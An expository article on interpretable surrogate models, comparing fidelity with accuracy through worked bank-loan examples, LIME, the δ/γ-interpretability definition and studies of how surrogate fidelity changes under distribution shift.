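# Robustness of interpretable surrogate models to changes in the underlying model and data

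## What a surrogate model is and what can change around it

A surrogate model is a simple model that people fit to the outputs of a complicated one and read to learn how the complicated one behaves. The complicated model, called the underlying model, the black box or the teacher, might be a neural network or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees. The surrogate might be a single decision tree (a short chain of yes/no questions that ends in a prediction), a few if-then rules or a linear formula with five coefficients.

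Using a readable model from the start avoids the need for a surrogate. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) recommends this wherever possible, but accepts that a more complex model often predicts better and must then be explained afterwards. Commercial models are also often available only through an interface that returns predictions, as *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) points out for medicine. An analyst can still build a surrogate by sending inputs through the interface, recording the outputs and fitting a simple model to the pairs.

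### The fitting problem

Write $f$ for the underlying model and $\mathcal{G}$ for the family of simple models under consideration, say all decision trees. Vidal and Ferry state the task in a general form:

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g, f) + \lambda R(g)$$

Here $L$ measures how much the surrogate $g$ disagrees with $f$ over some set of inputs, $R$ measures the complexity of $g$ (the number of leaves in a tree, or of non-zero coefficients in a formula), and $\lambda$ sets how heavily complexity is penalized. If $L$ is the share of inputs on which the two models disagree and $R$ counts leaves, then $\lambda = 0.01$ means that an extra leaf is justified only if it reduces disagreement by at least one percentage point. Neither $L$ nor $R$ uses the true outcomes, such as who actually repaid a loan.

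The set of inputs is up to the analyst, who can use real data or invent some. An early method, TREPAN, does both. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, designed it to turn a neural network into a decision tree, and they started from a weakness of ordinary tree learning: the further down the tree one goes, the fewer training examples are left for choosing the next question. TREPAN tops them up with pseudo-data, artificial inputs that the network labels on request, so that at least 1,000 examples stand behind every question in their experiments. It always grows the tree next at the node with the largest value of

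$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node $n$ times the estimated disagreement there. A cap of 15 questions does the work of the complexity penalty. The algorithm draws the artificial values from each feature's own distribution in the training data, subject to the answers already given on the way down. Some of the resulting inputs may therefore be combinations that nobody would meet in practice.

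Most surrogates, including TREPAN's trees, are not guaranteed to match the underlying model on inputs where the two have not been compared. However, Vidal and Ferry describe a method that compiles a tree ensemble into an exact surrogate, a single decision tree that makes identical predictions on every input. This is computationally demanding, since even deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases).

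### Fidelity, and how it differs from accuracy

Fidelity is the closeness of the surrogate's outputs to the underlying model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. For a model that outputs labels, the usual measure is the share of inputs on which the labels match:

$$\text{label fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = f(x_i)]$$

For a model that outputs numbers, it is R-squared, with the underlying model's outputs in the place that the true values normally take:

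$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f(x_i) - g(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(x_i) - \bar f)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean of the underlying model's outputs. A value of 1 means perfect imitation, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than a constant.

In an invented example, a bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses anyone at 0.5 or above. The surrogate is a decision tree with two questions. Applicants 1 to 4, whose debts are low relative to income, get 0.2. Applicants 5 to 7 have high debts but no missed payment, and get 0.6. Applicants 8 to 10 have high debts and a missed payment, and get 0.8. Each value is the average of the underlying model's outputs for that group.

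| Applicant | Underlying model | Surrogate | Underlying label | Surrogate label | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | repay | repay | repaid |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | repay | repay | defaulted |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | repay | repay | repaid |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | repay | repay | repaid |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | repay | default | repaid |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | default | default | defaulted |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | default | default | repaid |
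| 8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | default | default | defaulted |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | default | default | repaid |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | default | default | defaulted |

The labels match for every applicant except applicant 5, so label fidelity is 9/10, or 90%. The squared differences between the two columns of probabilities add up to 0.12. The underlying model's outputs have a mean of 0.5, and their squared distances from that mean add up to 0.78. R-squared is therefore $1 - 0.12/0.78 \approx 0.85$.

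The two measures are sensitive to different errors. The surrogate is off by 0.2 for applicants 5 and 7, and R-squared counts both errors equally, whereas label fidelity counts only the one that flips a decision. Label fidelity is also easy to inflate. If the underlying model approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody scores 95%. Both values also apply only to these ten applicants. Among applicants 5 to 7, the labels match in two cases out of three, and R-squared is zero because the tree gives all three the same value.

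The last column of the table, which we have not used so far, is needed to measure accuracy, the agreement of a model with the truth. The underlying model is right about seven applicants and wrong about 2, 7 and 9. The surrogate repeats all three mistakes and adds one at applicant 5, so its accuracy is 60% while its fidelity is 90%. The copied mistakes are useful to an auditor, because a surrogate that corrected them would hide them. If applicant 5 had defaulted, the surrogate would have been more accurate than the underlying model, with seven correct predictions against six, at the same fidelity.

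In published results too, a surrogate's agreement with its model can be higher or lower than its accuracy. Craven and Shavlik extracted a tree from a network trained on heart-disease records. On test data, the tree agreed with the network in 94.1% of cases and was right in 81.8%, against 84.5% for the network. Imitating the network worked better here than learning directly from the true labels, which gave a standard tree learner an accuracy of only 71.0%. On a DNA task, their extracted tree was right more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%).

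*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports the opposite case, a linear surrogate fitted to a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate had high fidelity, with an R-squared of 0.92 against the network, but its R-squared against the real costs was only 0.67. The network itself reached 0.87, and a linear model fitted directly to the data reached 0.78. If all these figures refer to the same inputs, the surrogate's R-squared can be at most 0.13 below the directly fitted model's, because least-squares geometry limits the gap to the share of variance that the network leaves unexplained. The actual gap is 0.11, so most of the network's error must then have been of a kind that a linear formula can absorb, such as predicting costs that are too high across the board. A loss of this size is probably not typical, but it shows that high fidelity does not guarantee accuracy.

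Liu and Yang's study is the most direct test of how reliable a faithful surrogate is as a source of facts. They trained eight prediction models on records from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. A large language model, GPT-6 Astra, then wrote a surrogate for each of the 32 models by querying it. The surrogates' mean R-squared was 0.976. A surrogate faithful to a flawed copy must reproduce the flaw. The language model also listed 601 relationships in the eight original models as unexpected, but only 11% held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of variables.

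### Global and local surrogates

All the surrogates so far are global, meaning that each stands in for the underlying model over its whole range of inputs. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* uses car insurance as its running example. The analyst trains a complex pricing model, records its predictions on a second dataset and fits a readable model to those predictions.

Surrogates with higher global fidelity tend to be more complex. In the stroke study, an analyst's surrogate with 42 terms reached a mean R-squared of 0.959, while the language model's surrogates, with a median of 128 terms, reached the 0.976 already mentioned. The surrogates were also produced differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra terms. Still, for a human reader, a gain of 0.017 in R-squared does not justify a surrogate three times as long.

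A local surrogate gives up the ambition to be right everywhere. It imitates the underlying model only near one input, typically the one whose prediction somebody wants explained. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for any classifier. For a text, it works like this:

1. Rewrite the text $x$ as a list $x'$ of ones, one for each distinct word in it.
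2. Make $N$ variants by setting a random selection of the ones to zero.
3. Turn each variant $z'$ back into a text $z$, without the missing words, and record the underlying model's output $f(z)$.
4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off.
5. Select $K$ words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and fit a linear formula $g$ on those words by least squares, so as to keep $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$ small.

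The $K$ coefficients are the explanation. This is the general fitting problem with disagreement weighted towards $x$ and a complexity penalty that is zero up to $K$ words and infinite beyond. Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one post rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

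A linear formula can imitate a neural network well in a small region if the network's function $f$ is smooth. Within a distance $r$ of the input, $f$ differs from a linear function by an amount of order $r^2$. The squared error of the best linear surrogate therefore shrinks like $r^4$, while the variance of $f$ over the region shrinks only like $r^2$ (as long as the gradient of $f$ at the input is not zero), so R-squared approaches 1. This argument fails for an ensemble of decision trees because its output changes in steps. In a small enough region, the output is either constant, which leaves R-squared undefined, or has a jump, which a linear function fits poorly.

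Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, use "coverage" to mean the size of the region and treat it as a third quantity to balance against complexity and fidelity. They trained a neural network on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, then fitted logistic regressions to the network's labels inside circles of different radii around one point. Fidelity rose as the circle shrank, then levelled off. They also refitted the surrogate 500 times at each radius, each time on 200 newly drawn points. Fidelity again fell as the radius grew, and the refits varied slightly more. Decision trees with no size limit were smaller when fitted to smaller regions.

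The first feature's coefficient also changed, from positive in the widest circle to negative in the narrower ones. In the bank example, explanations of the same model's decision on the same application could tell an applicant that a longer employment history counts in her favour or against her, depending on a radius she never sees. An explanation fitted to a very small region also applies to hardly anybody else. Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer the surrogate with the larger coverage when complexity and fidelity are equal, and they suggest looking at a range of radii before choosing one. Much of their evidence comes from two-dimensional toy data, and they expect sampling to be harder with many features.

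A local fidelity figure therefore means little unless the region is reported with it. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures local fidelity as the root mean squared difference between the two models' outputs on 50,000 artificial inputs within a fixed radius. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, use an R-squared that gives nearby inputs more weight and ask analysts to report the neighbourhood along with the fit.

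### Four things that can change

Let $\text{Fid}(g, f; D)$ be the fidelity of surrogate $g$ to underlying model $f$ on inputs from a distribution $D$. The surrogate depends on $f$, on the sample $S$ used to fit it and, if it is local, on the input $x$ at its centre. Any of $D$, $S$, $x$ and $f$ can change while the others stay fixed. One then measures fidelity, the surrogate's content (its rules, splits or coefficients), or both.

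The first thing that can change is the distribution. The bank opens branches in a town where most applicants resemble numbers 5 to 7 in the table. The model and the tree are unchanged, so the content stays the same and only fidelity can change. Among these applicants, it is 67% instead of 90%. The bank can find this out on the first day, because measuring fidelity doesn't require knowing who repays. For the same reason, Liu and Yang could score surrogates on 7,686 patients who had entered the trial after the training period without looking at their outcomes. When the new distribution is unknown, one can consider worst-case fidelity, the lowest fidelity over a family of distributions.

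A surrogate can also change because it is fitted to a new sample. A second analyst at the bank draws a different thousand past applicants, or runs the same program with another random seed, and gets a different tree. Both quantities are worth measuring here. If each tree agrees with the underlying model on 90% of applicants, the two trees must agree with each other on at least 80%, since they can differ only where at least one of them departs from the model. This doesn't limit how much their questions can differ. One tree may begin with debt and the other with income. Structural stability is the extent to which the trees use the same questions.

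The third change, which concerns local surrogates, is in the input being explained. For example, a bank's explanation to an applicant it refused may name different reasons from its explanation to her neighbour, who earns slightly more. The difference between the two sets of coefficients is the explanation's sensitivity. One can also measure fidelity by checking how well the first applicant's surrogate predicts the model's output for the neighbour. This check matters because users often assume that an explanation for one input also applies to similar ones, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*

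Finally, the bank retrains its model every quarter, and the tree in the auditor's file describes last quarter's version. The auditor can measure the old tree's fidelity to the new model. If retraining moves applicant 4 from 0.3 to 0.6, the labels in the table match in eight cases instead of nine. She can also fit a new tree and compare its content with the old one. A difference between the trees is harder to judge here than after redrawing the sample, when the underlying model is unchanged and any change in the rules comes from the fitting. After retraining, the rules may have changed because the model did, and a surrogate that stayed the same would then be wrong. Likewise, a surrogate that stayed the same between the two neighbours would be wrong if the model treats them differently.

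The literature has no settled names for these cases. Subhash and colleagues found that different papers call the same property robustness, stability or even fidelity. They themselves use robustness only for the third change, and conclude that the issue does not arise for global explanations. Vidal and Ferry apply the word to whole machine-learning systems and include noise, corrupted labels, distribution shift and deliberate attack. Yao and colleagues use stability to cover both new random seeds and small changes to the input. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) calls good behaviour on slightly shifted inputs reliability, and gives fidelity a second meaning, the accuracy with which a simulation represents the physics. A paper can therefore report a robust surrogate without having tested it on new data. By Subhash and colleagues' definition, the bank's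 tree has no robustness problem even if its fidelity drops by a quarter in the next town.

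## A formal definition of a robust interpretable procedure

"Robustness" is used in so many senses that a mathematical definition would help. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues at IBM Research propose one in *TIP* (2017), defining interpretability and robustness through two inequalities about error rates. An earlier workshop paper by the same four authors, *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017), contains most of the definition in slightly different words.

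The definition compares an interpretable procedure to a teacher, whose explanations can be judged by testing a child before and after the lesson. The child corresponds to the *target model*, which is a simple model such as a linear formula or a small decision tree, though it can also be a person. The procedure gives the target model some information and is judged by how much the target model's error falls. The target model must stay in the same class throughout. For example, a linear formula can change its weights or use other features, but it can't add an interaction between two features, because it would then stop being a linear formula.

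Let $M_T$ be the target model, $\mathcal{H}$ the class it belongs to (say, all linear formulas) and $D_T$ the target distribution, meaning the inputs on which performance matters. Let $e_M$ be the expected error of a model $M$ on $D_T$ under some chosen loss. A procedure $P$ is $\delta$-interpretable if it produces a model $M_T'$ in $\mathcal{H}$ with

$$e_{M_T'} \leq \delta \cdot e_{M_T}$$

A $\delta$ of 0.75 means that the error falls to three quarters of its old value or less, so a smaller $\delta$ is better. If $\delta$ is above 1, the target model may have become worse, in which case the teacher was "interpretable but bad". Almost any procedure that returns a model of the right class satisfies the inequality for some $\delta$, so the definition is useful for grading procedures but sets no threshold that they must meet.

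The definition also leaves out the underlying model. In a narrower version, the procedure derives information $I$ from a complex model $M_C$ and produces a model $M_T(I)$ in $\mathcal{H}$ that satisfies the same inequality. The information can be the underlying model's confidence. In most of the experiments in *TIP*, the procedure weights each training example by the probability that the underlying model assigns to the recorded label, then retrains the target model. Examples with low probabilities count for less, but the labels are still the true ones.

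The two papers apply the term "interpretable" to different things. In the workshop paper, Dhurandhar and colleagues call the underlying model $\delta$-interpretable if at least one suitable procedure exists, whereas *TIP* rates each procedure separately. The workshop paper also says that the target model need not be readable, since it is only a benchmark, while *TIP* focuses mostly on target models that people can understand directly.

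### Why there is a second sample

In practice nobody has $D_T$, only a sample $S_T$ from it, and the sample may lack the cases on which a model fails. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore add a second sample, $S_R$, from another distribution, $D_R$. Writing $\hat{e}^{S}_{M}$ for the error of $M$ measured on sample $S$, they call a procedure $(\delta, \gamma)$-interpretable if it produces a model $M_T' \in \mathcal{H}$ that satisfies both of these:

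$$\hat{e}_{M_T'}^{S_T} \leq \delta \cdot \hat{e}_{M_T}^{S_T} \quad \text{(performance)}$$

$$\hat{e}_{M_T'}^{S_R} - \hat{e}_{M_T'}^{S_T} \leq \gamma \cdot \left(\hat{e}_{M_T}^{S_R} - \hat{e}_{M_T}^{S_T}\right) \quad \text{(robustness)}$$

The left side of the second inequality is the rise in the new model's error from the first sample to the second, and the bracket on the right is the same rise for the old model. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the new model's error rises at most 90% as much as the old model's. The workshop paper has the same pair of inequalities with $M_T(I)$ in place of $M_T'$. It calls $D_R$ "the adversarial distribution", while *TIP* allows any distribution and gives three ways to obtain one. These are attacks that imperceptibly alter each test input to fool the model, a shift between the training data and the data seen in deployment, and random noise in the inputs or labels.

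The argument for the second sample is that robustness only matters when the test data are incomplete. If one could test a model on every input in its domain, and it were accurate on all of them, robustness would not be a further concern. A short proposition formalizes this point. If $D_R = D_T$ and true errors replace measured ones, both sides of the robustness inequality become zero, which leaves plain $\delta$-interpretability.

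This is right for a model that makes no errors, but otherwise it needs a condition. Because expected error is an average, it can be low even for a model that fails on a rare group of inputs, and it rises if that group becomes common. Dhurandhar and colleagues do assume that the new samples are at least moderately likely under the target distribution, and this can be quantified. If no input is more than $c$ times as likely under $D_R$ as under $D_T$, the error on $D_R$ is at most $c$ times the error on $D_T$. With $c = 2$, an error of 0.15 can rise to at most 0.30. But one of the tests in *TIP* uses sets of handwritten digits that contain only a single digit each, which makes $c$ about 10, and for the same error of 0.15 the bound then allows an error of 100%.

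Dhurandhar and colleagues call robustness an "orthogonal" metric, meaning a separate one that can be added to performance when an application needs it. Some of their figures fit this description. They compare five ways of choosing 200 example digits for a classifier that gives each new image the label of its nearest example. Relative to a random choice, $\delta$ ranges from 0.57 to 1.15, yet $\gamma$ stays between 0.96 and 0.98. (The workshop paper gives one of these methods, MMD-critic, a $\delta$ of 0.24 instead of 0.92. The accuracies in *TIP*, 74.1% before and 76.3% after, support the higher value.) A procedure can also improve one metric and worsen the other. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the outputs of another of the same size to protect it from attacks, makes the network less accurate ($\delta = 1.27$) but reduces the damage from an attack ($\gamma = 0.8$).

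### A worked example

Suppose a small decision tree has an error of 0.20 on $S_T$ and 0.30 on $S_R$. A procedure then produces another small tree, with an error of 0.15 on $S_T$. The table gives two possible results for this tree on $S_R$, and a third, worse tree for comparison.

| Tree | Error on $S_T$ | Error on $S_R$ | Rise | Smallest $\delta$ | Smallest $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | |
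| Improved, result A | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Improved, result B | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Worse tree | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.5 | 0 |

With result A, the procedure is (0.75, 0.9)-interpretable, because $0.15/0.20 = 0.75$ and $0.09/0.10 = 0.9$. With result B, $\gamma$ is above 1, so the new tree counts as less robust than the original even though it makes fewer errors on both samples. The worse tree has a perfect $\gamma$ but is never better than the original. A bank that expects its applicants to change would choose the improved tree under either result. The robustness inequality measures only how much error rises, so it is easy to misread unless the errors are reported too.

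Result B has a counterpart in *TIP*. On simulated data, a weighting procedure raised the accuracy of a linear model from 0.766 to 0.782. Dhurandhar and colleagues then flipped 10% of the labels, which lowered the accuracies to 0.710 and 0.722. They report the procedure as (0.931, 1.071)-interpretable. The improved model was still the better one after the flips, and a $\gamma$ above 1 was to be expected. When someone flips a random fraction $q$ of the labels, a model with error $e$ ends up with an expected error of

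$$e(1-q) + (1-e)q = e + q(1-2e)$$

The rise, $q(1-2e)$, is larger for a more accurate model because it has more correct answers to lose. For the errors here, 0.234 and 0.218, the formula predicts a $\gamma$ of $0.564/0.532 \approx 1.06$. The two axes aren't orthogonal under this kind of noise, since any improvement in accuracy pushes $\gamma$ above 1.

A reported $\gamma$ of 0 can also be mistaken for perfect robustness. Dhurandhar and colleagues enter this value, and set $D_R$ equal to $D_T$, where the original study had no robustness test. They do this for seven of the thirteen procedures in their summary table, including LIME.

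### Can a procedure pass while misdescribing the model?

Both inequalities use error on data. Neither compares the new target model with the underlying model, even though a surrogate must agree with the underlying model to describe it. It is not hard to construct a procedure that achieves a good $\delta$ but leaves the reader worse informed.

Take a task with two labels, and let the underlying model have an error of $e_f$, the tree an error of $e_g$, and both be wrong together on a share $b$ of the inputs. With only two labels, the tree and the model disagree exactly where one of them is wrong and the other is right, so

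$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - (e_g + e_f - 2b)$$

Suppose that the underlying model is wrong about 10 applicants in 100. The original tree is wrong about the same 10 and 10 others, so its error is 0.20 and its fidelity is 90%. The improved tree is wrong about 15 applicants, none of whom are among the model's 10. Its error is 0.15, so $\delta$ is 0.75 as before, but its fidelity has dropped to 75%. An auditor who uses the improved tree to understand the bank's model will miss all 10 of the model's mistakes and attribute to it 15 that it doesn't make. The robustness inequality doesn't measure this loss of fidelity either, because it also relies on the true labels.

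A surrogate's fidelity and accuracy can differ by at most the underlying model's error rate, because wherever that model is right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing. If the model is right 99% of the time, the gap is at most one percentage point, and a low error on data is nearly as good as a measure of fidelity. On shifted data, however, the same model might be wrong 20% of the time, and the gap could reach 20 points. Error on data is therefore least reliable as a substitute for fidelity on samples like $S_R$, which the definition introduces for the sake of robustness.

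The running example in *TIP*, a study of medical insurance claims, shows the difference in real data. The complex model uses 264 groups of diagnoses, and the linear target model uses only 32. Their prediction errors, as a percentage of mean spending, were 96.52% and 103.64%. A selection procedure added 19 of the finer diagnosis groups to the linear model, which reduced its error to 95.83%, for a $\delta$ of 0.925. Adding variables stretches the rule that the model must stay in the same class, but *TIP* defends this on the grounds that experts still find the result readable. The simple model now had a lower error than the complex one, so the two must disagree somewhere, and by this definition the disagreement counts in the simple model's favour.

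The other case involves CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Dhurandhar and colleagues trained a network that classified 84.5% of the test images correctly and tried to use it to improve four smaller ones. The smallest reached 73.15% accuracy with ordinary training and 76.27% when the training examples were weighted by the large network's confidence. Distillation, which trains the small network to reproduce the large one's output probabilities, lowered its accuracy to 65.84%. So $\delta$ was about 1.27 for distillation, which aims at imitation, and 0.88 for weighting, which keeps the true labels. The reported scores are all accuracies, so they do not measure which version of the small network agreed more with the large one.

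Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. When the network is wrong about an input, an extracted rule can match the network or the truth, but not both. Zhou proposes separating two goals. People who extract rules *using* a network want good rules about the world and should ignore fidelity, while those who extract rules *for* a network want to understand it and should ignore accuracy. Under this division, $\delta$-interpretability with error measured on data is a definition for the first group.

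Dhurandhar and colleagues could reply that nothing ties them to error on data, because the definition leaves the loss open. Their own summary table includes a case with fidelity as the metric. It comes from a study that predicted diabetes from the records of 578 patients, in which an ordinary decision tree agreed with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) at a fidelity of 0.85 and a tree extracted from the forest at 0.94. The disagreement fell from 0.15 to 0.06, so $\delta$ is 0.4. Once the underlying model's outputs take the place of the true labels, the second inequality becomes a statement about the robustness of fidelity. With $g$ for the old surrogate and $g'$ for the new one, it reads

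$$\text{Fid}(g', f; S_T) - \text{Fid}(g', f; S_R) \leq \gamma \cdot \left[\text{Fid}(g, f; S_T) - \text{Fid}(g, f; S_R)\right]$$

This is a reasonable way to compare two surrogates under shift. Dhurandhar and colleagues also mention taking the largest $\delta$ over several distributions, which would make it a worst-case measure. The diabetes study had no second sample, so *TIP* reports no such value.

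The reply works, but it leaves the definition with less content. If the loss can be fidelity in one row of a table, factory yield in another and the share of important words found in a third, then $\delta$ is just a ratio of two errors, and calling a procedure "0.4-interpretable" means little without the metric. *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) uses the same term differently. It calls one system $\delta$-interpretable by another at an input if their outputs there are less than $\delta$ apart, and defines the degree of interpretability as the share of inputs for which this holds. For labels, that share is the label fidelity. A surrogate that copies a useless model perfectly would therefore get the maximum score under this definition, but may score zero under the other.

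Another defence of the definition is that an interpretation should be useful. In the workshop paper, Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that an interpretation has to relate to the task at hand, since otherwise anything could pass as an explanation of anything else. An outside observer also can judge the target model's understanding only by its performance. This defence has some merit, since a faithful tree that no one can use is not much of an explanation. But performance can improve for reasons that have little to do with the underlying model. Under the general form of the definition, even a procedure that never uses the underlying model and simply supplies better training data would get credit.

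The opening example in *TIP* is also hard to reconcile with this defence. A neural network detected malware very well, but people then found that it relied mainly on how grammatical the comments in the code were. They had learned something about the network itself, whereas a simple rule that ignored comments and recognized malware by its behaviour could have achieved a lower error, and so a better $\delta$, without anyone learning what the network was doing.

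The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) warns in its material on evaluating explanations that a surrogate can match a black box's predictive performance without using the same reasoning. It recommends checking "internal fidelity" by explaining both models' predictions on the same inputs and counting how many of the most important features they have in common.

Some users of interpretable procedures want to learn about the world rather than about the model. In one experiment in *TIP*, a random forest predicted from a molecule's chemistry whether people would find its smell pleasant, with an error of 0.24. Its confidence scores helped reduce the error of a sparse linear model from 0.32 to 0.26. Chemistry experts recognized the five most important features as describing the molecule's shape and the movement of charge within it, and further studies followed. *Reliability,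 Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) argues that accurate predictions and a faithful explanation of the model do not show that the model works the way the phenomenon does. They can suggest hypotheses, which then need outside corroboration. The experts in the smell experiment used the features this way, as a reason for more experiments.

### Faithful surrogates that gain nothing

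Conversely, a surrogate can match the underlying model well but would fail the test in *TIP*. *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh's paper with the insurance example, is about this case. It defines the linearity score $\lambda(f)$ of a network $f$ as the R-squared fidelity of the best linear surrogate. A score near 1 means the network computes something close to a linear formula, whatever the data look like.

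*Fidelity Isn't Accuracy* (Eshbaugh, 2025), a version of the paper under another title, compares three models on each of four datasets: a linear model fitted to the true values, a neural network, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network. One dataset is artificial, generated from $y = x \sin(x)$ plus noise. The others cover medical insurance costs, concrete strength and California house values. The first three columns of numbers below give R-squared against the true values. The last column gives $\delta$, computed from the squared errors of the linear model (as the target model) and the surrogate (as its replacement).

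| Dataset | Linear model | Network | Surrogate | Linearity score | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| Insurance costs | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Concrete strength | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| California housing | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 1.02 |

The insurance row corrects a figure used earlier. The paper's text gives the surrogate's R-squared against the real costs as 0.67, but this appears to be a mistake, since 0.6659 is the linearity score for the concrete data. The paper's tables give 0.7835, and an average of 0.7832 over five runs. The surrogate is therefore no less accurate than a linear model fitted directly to the costs, and the inference drawn from a gap of 0.11 no longer holds.

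The main finding still holds after the correction. The insurance surrogate has a fidelity of 0.92, yet it keeps none of the network's advantage over plain linear regression. The artificial dataset is the extreme case. Because $x \sin(x)$ is symmetric about zero, the best straight line through it is flat and explains none of its variation.

Eshbaugh suggests that the part of a network that a linear surrogate misses may contribute disproportionately to its accuracy. The numbers don't require that. Suppose the network's errors are pure noise, unrelated to anything in the inputs. The surrogate's squared error is then the network's squared error plus the squared distance between surrogate and network, and a line of algebra gives

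$$R^2_{\text{surrogate}} = \lambda(f) \cdot R^2_{\text{network}}$$

For insurance costs, this predicts $0.919 \times 0.867 \approx 0.80$, against a measured 0.78. The predicted and measured values are 0.57 and 0.58 for concrete, and 0.55 and 0.57 for housing. So the surrogates lose about as much accuracy as their imperfect fidelity implies, and this loss happens to be about as large as the network's whole lead over linear regression.

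Least squares finds the linear formula with the smallest squared error on the data, so no linear surrogate can beat it on those data, however well the surrogate imitates the network. This is a weakness of $\delta$-interpretability. If the target model is already the best of its class, no procedure can get a $\delta$ below 1, and the definition doesn't distinguish an excellent description of the network from a poor one. The gains in *TIP* were possible because its target models still had room to improve.

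Eshbaugh also tested the effect of distribution shift by fitting a network and its linear surrogate for the California data on the middle 80% of the income range, then scoring both there and on the lowest and highest 10%. Eshbaugh reports the following root mean squared errors, in hundreds of thousands of dollars.

| Income group | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
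| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the lowest group, the surrogate's fidelity falls by more than half while its error goes down. In the highest group, its fidelity rises slightly while its error goes up, and the surrogate is now about \$8,600 more accurate than the network it is supposed to explain. An analyst who saw only the surrogate's error on the new samples would have misjudged its fidelity both times. This is a single dataset, and the drop to 0.289 may look worse than it is. R-squared divides the disagreement between the two models by the variance of the network's outputs, so if those outputs vary less among low-income districts, the score falls even when the dollar difference between the models' predictions has not grown.

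## Fidelity when the data distribution shifts

A surrogate can agree with the underlying model on every input in a dataset and still rely on the wrong feature. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example with two perfectly correlated features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The underlying model predicts 1 if $x_2 \geq 0$, and the surrogate predicts 1 if $x_1 \geq 0$. The surrogate's fidelity is 100% on this data but drops sharply if the features become independent.

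The size of the loss depends on how much correlation remains. If both features are normal with mean zero and correlation $r$, the share of inputs on which the two models agree is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

This is because, once the inputs are rescaled to form a round cloud, the boundaries of the two models are lines through its centre that cross at an angle of $\arccos(r)$. The models disagree in two opposite wedges between the lines, which take up $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of the circle.

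| Correlation $r$ | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% |
| 0 | 50% |

The loss is steepest at the start, and is already 4.5 percentage points at a correlation of 0.99. Suppose the bank's model uses an applicant's postcode and the surrogate uses income. In a city where the two are closely correlated, an auditor who reads the surrogate will conclude that the bank ignores postcodes. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that people often read surrogates to find out how a model will behave elsewhere, for example whether it will still work at another hospital.

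More data of the same kind won't expose the mistake, because no record separates the two features. But the auditor can invent an applicant with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, and a single query will show which feature the model uses. The hard part is choosing which inputs to query.

Much larger models can also produce similar outputs for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tests whether openly available language models can stand in for closed ones on four classification benchmarks. Models with similar predictions often differed sharply in which parts of the input mattered. These stand-ins aren't interpretable surrogates, but the result suggests that matching predictions are not enough to infer that two models rely on the same reasons.

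### How far fidelity can fall

When a shift makes no input more than $c$ times as likely, the surrogate's disagreement with the model, like error, can grow at most $c$-fold. The bank's tree reaches this limit in the new town if everyone there resembles applicants 5 to 7. Each of those three types is then 10/3 times as common as before, and disagreement rises from 10% to 33%.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for local explanations. The overall error $F$ splits into the error $R$ inside a region $A$ that matters to the reader and the error outside it:

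$$F = P(A)\,R + P(\text{not } A)\,R_{\text{outside}}$$

It follows that $R \leq F/P(A)$. With an overall error of 5%, the error can be as high as 50% in a region that holds a tenth of the inputs. An explanation can also have a very low error inside the region and a high error overall.

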